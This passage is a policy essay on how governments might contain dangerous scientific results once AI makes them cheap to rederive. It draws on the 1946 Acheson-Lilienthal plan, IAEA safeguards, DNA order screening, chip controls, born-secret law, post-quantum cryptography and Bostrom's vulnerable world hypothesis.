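Governments have so far been reluctant to restrict open-weight models. After Kimi K3 came out, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. @IT reports that 235 companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, says that Washington debated a ban and rejected it. The same report describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who use a small model offline to diagnose cassava disease. Neither use needs a model that can rederive dangerous science,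 so a ban on only the most capable models would not affect them at first. As smaller models became more capable, governments would have to either extend the ban to models like these or let the dangerous ability spread.

Even the restrictions on Astra are meant to be temporary. OpenAI says they cause more friction than it wants in the long run, and it plans to relax them as its safeguards improve and more defenders gain access.

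## What containment would require once rederivation is cheap

If all four premises are true of some dangerous results, anyone with a modest budget can rederive them, and restricting AI models only delays this. Governments can no longer keep the knowledge from outsiders, but it does no harm until someone acts on it. They could still control the materials needed to act on it or the computers that carry out the derivation. They could also punish people who pass the results on, or build defences that make them harmless.

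### The plan of 1946

American officials faced a similar problem soon after the first atomic bombs. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how to control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

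The consultants did not expect secrecy to last, because competent scientists everywhere already knew most of the basic physics and other countries had strong reasons to build their own bombs. They thought the American monopoly would look very different within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb after about three and a half years, with help from spies.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected one alternative to secrecy, a treaty banning atomic weapons and enforced by inspectors, because making nuclear fuel and bombs involves many of the same steps. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what each country intended. A single plant of one type might need 300 of them. The report also doubted that talented people would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". And inspectors who did no research might not recognise a plant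 that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

The consultants based their plan on uranium instead. They were confident that nobody could make atomic explosives without it, and believed rich deposits were rare. An international Atomic Development Authority would own all uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive materials, and eventually run some power stations under licence.

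Giving the Authority sole ownership would make violations much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine it didn't own would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to find out what each mine was for, as they would if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions, and other countries would have time to respond and plants of their own to use.

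The United States would have to share some secrets to set this up. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Later disclosures would come in stages, with the design of the bomb last. The committee was willing to accept that other countries could build a bomb somewhat sooner in return for control over materials.

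### Why the plan failed, and what survives

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violations and said that no country could veto them. The United States would start destroying its bombs only after the plan was in force. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the Soviet government had been cautiously interested in the original report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. The Soviets proposed instead that disarmament come before international control.

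In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The US Department of Energy describes the plan as "a dead letter by early 1947".

A milder proposal might have failed too. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin followed the talks closely, but he had already started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Soviet negotiator, Andrei Gromyko, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Truman also would not give up American bombs without guarantees.

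The plan also had a technical weakness, because controlling a material works only while it stays scarce. By the 1950s geologists had found that uranium was more abundant than the consultants had believed, and Summerscales notes that controlling every mine was no longer workable.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, took on only part of the Authority's role. It checks how countries use nuclear material but does not own the mines and plants. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. In the five nuclear-weapon states recognised under the main nuclear treaty, it covers only selected facilities.

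A history published by Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, points out that these are the methods the 1946 report considered inadequate. The methods have missed some programmes for years. The IAEA has concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and that some of its activities used undeclared material.

Only nine countries are thought to have nuclear weapons, though the basic physics has been public for about 80 years. Safeguards on nuclear materials are only part of the reason, since alliances, treaties and the cost of a programme have also helped keep the number low. But this is the best evidence that controlling materials can limit a weapon's spread after the knowledge is public.

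### Screening DNA orders

Controlling materials requires a scarce ingredient, or a service that attackers cannot easily do without. In biology the leading candidate is synthetic DNA. Laboratories order it from specialised companies, and some make it themselves on benchtop machines. Companies that screen orders compare them with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was mostly voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the White House made it a condition of federal research funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check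 their customers, screen orders with software that NIST, a federal standards agency, has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. Apart from limited offline use, new benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. If a researcher breaks the rules, their whole institution can lose its funding.

The policy doesn't cover laboratories without federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other gaps that biosecurity experts have pointed out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that buyers could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States, does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and does not control other ways of modifying DNA.

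Some suppliers want the law to go further. In Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an executive at a DNA company complains that responsible suppliers can lose orders to those that skip screening. A Senate bill described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* would require all gene synthesis providers to screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests such rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States.

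By 2030, biosecurity funders at Sentinel Bio want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). They also want to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

This last target addresses the weakest-link problem. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and 90% of those would catch a given dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them and avoid being caught. Keeping buyers uncertain about who screens helps only if being caught has consequences. If nobody follows up on refused orders, a buyer who tries three suppliers at random has about a 63% chance that at least one will accept.

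Adding the sequence from a suppressed result to a screening list that suppliers can read would reveal it. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped develop, compares orders with its list in encrypted form so that suppliers need not see the list. But any list may miss new designs. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its dangerous function. To catch such sequences, screening software would have to predict what they do, which is much harder than matching them to known ones.

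### Controlling chips and AI development

Governments could also try to control the derivation itself by restricting computing hardware. The most capable AI models need large numbers of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Governments could keep a register of these chips, license the largest training runs, and inspect data centres to check that developers follow the rules.

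*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do the inspections. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep enough records to show how training had produced that snapshot, and inspectors could check the records by repeating parts of the training. Governments would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could secretly assemble a large number of them.

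This could show whether a developer had kept to limits on a model's size or training data, but not what people asked the finished model to derive. The same data centre can help design medicines and rederive dangerous results, so inspectors would have to judge each user's purpose, as inspectors of uranium mines would have had to. To avoid this, an international agency could own the largest data centres and rent out computing time. But it would then need to watch its customers' work, which would seriously reduce their privacy and commercial secrecy.

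The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report said the Atomic Development Authority had to stay at the forefront of research, because otherwise it would not recognise new dangers. An AI agency would likewise need to know which results its customers could derive. It might have to derive dangerous results itself, and it would then have to keep each of them secret.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These rules limit who can buy the chips but not what buyers do with them. No international body appears to inspect AI data centres the way the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities.

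The biggest weakness of hardware control is that a derivation will probably need fewer chips every year. If better algorithms kept making AI about three times cheaper every year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a derivation that now needs 59,000 chips for a day would need one chip for a day after ten years. Controls on nuclear material don't weaken this way, because physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb. Chip controls could give defenders time, but permanent control would eventually have to cover ordinary computers.

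Governments might support such controls in principle and still fail to agree on them. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of nuclear diplomacy between 1944 and 1951, found that radical plans for international control can win broad support. But according to Summerscales's summary, it also warns that countries put their own security ahead of cooperation and that secrecy makes them trust each other less.

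### Laws on derived knowledge

A law could try to stop people from passing on a result after they have rederived it. The United States has had such a law for nuclear weapons since 1946, and under the "born secret" doctrine it covers even independent discoveries. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the 1946 act and its 1954 replacement were the only US statutes that had set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

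The *Progressive* case tested the doctrine in 1979. The government had to show that the magazine had "reason to believe" the information would be used to injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson note that the judge, Robert Warren, seemed to assume this once he decided that the information could do harm. A developer that has publicly warned that its models might reveal nuclear secrets could find it hard to argue that it had no reason to expect harm.

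Judge Warren's injunction kept the article out of print for about six months. During that time, a researcher found a report containing similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, then described the main ideas in a letter to a senator, which a Wisconsin newspaper printed in September 1979. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the doctrine was constitutional.

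The attempt to suppress the article attracted people who wanted to show that the secret was already within reach. Craig Gidney expected Google's withheld quantum circuits to attract attention for a similar reason. A law against sharing derived knowledge may therefore work better when the government can apply it privately, before there is anything to publish.

In the 1990s, for example, an Australian company called Silex Systems developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers. The US government classified the technology in 2001, even though a private company had invented it. Silex had good reasons to comply, because it was working with American partners and the Australian government cooperated.

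The Federation of American Scientists at first called this the only case of its kind, then corrected itself after hearing from current and former Department of Energy officials. They recalled another laser enrichment technology, and work on laser fusion by a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s. A 1972 public notice had also told anyone developing a way to separate isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass) to inform the government once the method worked. The government could then tell them what to keep secret.

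Developers could have a similar duty to report when a model derives certain kinds of results. They already keep records of what their models do, and officials could name the broad subjects to be reported without revealing the exact secrets. But this duty would not cover someone who ran an open-weight model on a private computer and told nobody.

Zhang and Henderson think an open-weight model's published parameters might be born secret if people could extract nuclear weapons information from them. For a closed model with effective filters, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. They want the government to set clear thresholds and to help developers test models before release. A federal system might also override state laws on nuclear information.

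They end by suggesting that if an ordinary person can use AI to reconstruct a nuclear secret, governments should perhaps focus less on restricting information and more on later steps. When nuclear secrecy fails, governments can at least rely on legal controls over uranium and plutonium. Biology appears to have no born-secret law, and one as broad as the nuclear version could restrict a great deal of medical research.

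### Defences that outlast the secret

The most reliable way to deal with a dangerous result is to make it useless. The result then has to stay secret only until the vulnerable systems are fixed. Cryptography is the best current example. NIST published its first three standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024, and the US government aims to remove as much of the quantum risk as it can by 2035. Once everyone has replaced the vulnerable systems, a better quantum circuit for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography will be of little use.

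The survival formula shows how much the speed of the repair matters. The table gives the chance that a secret lasts until the repair is finished, both at the RAND rate for software flaws (5.76% a year) and at ten times the equivalent continuous rate.

| Time needed for the repair | Secret lasts at the RAND rate | Secret lasts at ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 99% | 86% |
| 2 years | 89% | 31% |
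| 10 years | 55% | 0.3% |

If AI raises the rediscovery rate this much, secrecy could still protect systems during a quick software update but would be almost useless during a ten-year switch to new encryption. Defenders could start earlier or work faster.

A repair may also come too late to protect information that has already been copied. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a suitable quantum computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed adding the number of years the messages must stay private to the number of years it will take to replace the encryption. If a code-breaking machine will exist before that total has passed, the messages are at risk. For example, if medical records must stay private for 25 years and replacing the encryption takes ten, the machine has to be at least 35 years away to keep them safe.

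Many hazards cannot be patched the way software can. For example, no single measure protects the human body against every possible pathogen. Gronvall argues, in the report by 王, that DNA screening is only one tool and that governments should invest more in vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic began naturally or deliberately. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if it succeeds, people would need other protection while manufacturers made enough doses.

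Broad defences also help keep a threat secret. Better ventilation, stocks of masks and early detection of outbreaks protect against many diseases, so preparing them doesn't reveal which one a government fears. IBM's changes to the Data Encryption Standard, by contrast, were specific enough to leave evidence of the secret attack they were meant to block.

### Monitoring for a hazard with no bottleneck

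A result could be easy to derive, easy to use with ordinary materials, and impossible to defend against. Nick Bostrom imagines such a case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which physicists discover a simple way to make nuclear explosions from common materials. A nuclear bomb actually needs rare material and a large organisation, but nobody knew that before studying the physics.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output for over ten years. He thinks the present world is vulnerable because governments have limited power to prevent crimes, there is no effective global government, and people's motives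 vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could.

He considers restricting technology and changing what people want, but doubts that either can be a general solution. He concludes that if individuals could make a cheap weapon, governments would need extremely effective preventive policing. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI systems examine the recordings, and human officers investigate anything suspicious. Global governance would also have to make every country take part, since people could otherwise prepare an attack wherever controls were weakest.

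Even a small gap in containment would matter. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a population of eight billion would include about 8,000 of them, and a system that stopped 99.9% of them would miss eight.

The most serious objection is that such surveillance could enable tyranny. A government that could see and hear everyone could find its opponents before they organised, and a global system would leave them nowhere to flee. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could be abused and could help a despotic government stay in power. He claims only that the danger of easily made weapons should count as a reason for such a system, not that it is enough by itself to justify one. His example includes some protection for privacy, such as automatic blurring, and close monitoring of the officers. A tyrant could remove these safeguards, so they would help only under a government that wanted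 to keep them.

If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, it would raise 800,000 false alarms daily. In Bostrom's example, human officers check alarms before anyone intervenes, which would prevent some wrongful arrests but require a very large staff. Officials would also have to decide which knowledge was too dangerous, and people outside the permitted group could not check their reasons. A mistaken ban could last for decades because the evidence against it would be secret.

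Creating institutions that never lapse is harder still. War or a change of government could interrupt monitoring. A system with a 0.5% chance of breaking down each year would have about a 61% chance of lasting a century without a breakdown and an 8% chance of lasting five centuries. Bostrom's argument does not require perfection, because a system that works most of the time could still be safer than none. But this supports reducing the danger for as long as possible, a weaker goal than permanent containment.

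Bostrom also argues for preparing before the danger is obvious, since governments might not have time to build such a system afterwards. But a government could misuse the system even if nobody ever discovered the technology it was meant to stop.

### What ten more years are worth

Delaying the spread of a dangerous result is easier for institutions than containing it permanently, but the value of the delay depends on what people do with the time. Suppose a dangerous result, once public, has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe until a defence exists, and the defence will be ready 15 years from now. If the result becomes public today, the total risk is about 26%. If it becomes public in ten years, only five years remain before the defence is ready, and the risk is about 10%.

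Now suppose that nobody starts work on the defence until the result is public, and that the work still takes 15 years. The risk after release is then 26% whether release happens today or in ten years. A ten-year delay is still worth having because everyone is safer during those ten years.

The public therefore benefits most from ten more years if defenders know roughly what to prepare for and have the money to begin. They can replace a vulnerable encryption method without knowing the exact attack, and they may be able to prepare broad protection against biological hazards without knowing which pathogen to expect. If a useful defence depends on the suppressed result, the holders must share that result with enough researchers to build the defence, and each one adds to the risk of a leak.

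Delay can also benefit the wrong people. A government that secretly holds a weapon gets ten more years as the only one able to use it. An attacker who already knows the result also gains if secrecy keeps the public from seeing that it needs a defence. Patients may miss out on a medicine that the same secret could have led to. The case for delay is strongest when the result has few peaceful uses, attackers probably don't have it yet, and defenders will use the time better than attackers will.

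Secrecy can slow the people it is meant to protect. In December 1945 a committee of scientists from the American bomb project recommended quickly releasing a large body of scientific information, even without international control. It also thought that releasing some more sensitive theory would eventually improve national security. Barnard and colleagues believed the committee's reason was probably that continued secrecy could damage American research. The committee still wanted to keep the details of weapons and production plants secret. AI could make it harder to decide what to release, because the released theory might be enough to rederive some of those details.

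### Which controls suit which hazards

Governments may be able to intervene earlier when a dangerous result requires new data (a data-bound hazard) than when it follows from public premises (a derivation-bound hazard). The experiments needed to collect new data can attract attention before anyone has the result, whereas an outsider working from public premises may do nothing observable until they start gathering materials. Publishing the missing data removes the earlier opportunity and leaves only the controls that suit a derivation-bound hazard.

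| Control | When it could work for a derivation-bound hazard | When it could work for a data-bound hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and equipment | Using the result requires something scarce or traceable | Either the missing experiments or the final use requires something scarce or traceable |
| Chips and AI development | The derivation needs more computing than people can get without a licence | AI is needed to choose or interpret the experiments, and laboratories cannot manage without it |
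| Laws on derived knowledge | Most derivations run on models whose owners keep records and obey the law | The few laboratories able to produce the data agree not to publish it |
| Defence | The repair is finished before the derivation becomes cheap, or works without knowledge of the result | Defenders can finish the repair while outsiders are still doing experiments |
| Global monitoring | It covers private computers or can stop people before they use the result | It covers every laboratory able to do the experiments |

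These conditions also determine how controls can work together. If a weapon is limited mainly by the difficulty of deriving it and also needs rare material, chip controls might add a few years of delay, while controls on the material might protect for longer. If a biological hazard is limited mainly by experimental data, DNA screening could slow both the experiments and the final use, giving governments time to prepare vaccines and hospitals.

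The hardest case is a derivation-bound hazard that anyone can use with ordinary materials and that has no defence. Controls on DNA or uranium would not prevent its use, and laws would not deter someone willing to kill millions. Chip controls could delay rederivation until it could run on a private computer. After that, only monitoring of the kind Bostrom describes could stop people from using the result, and it would have to continue until someone found a defence.
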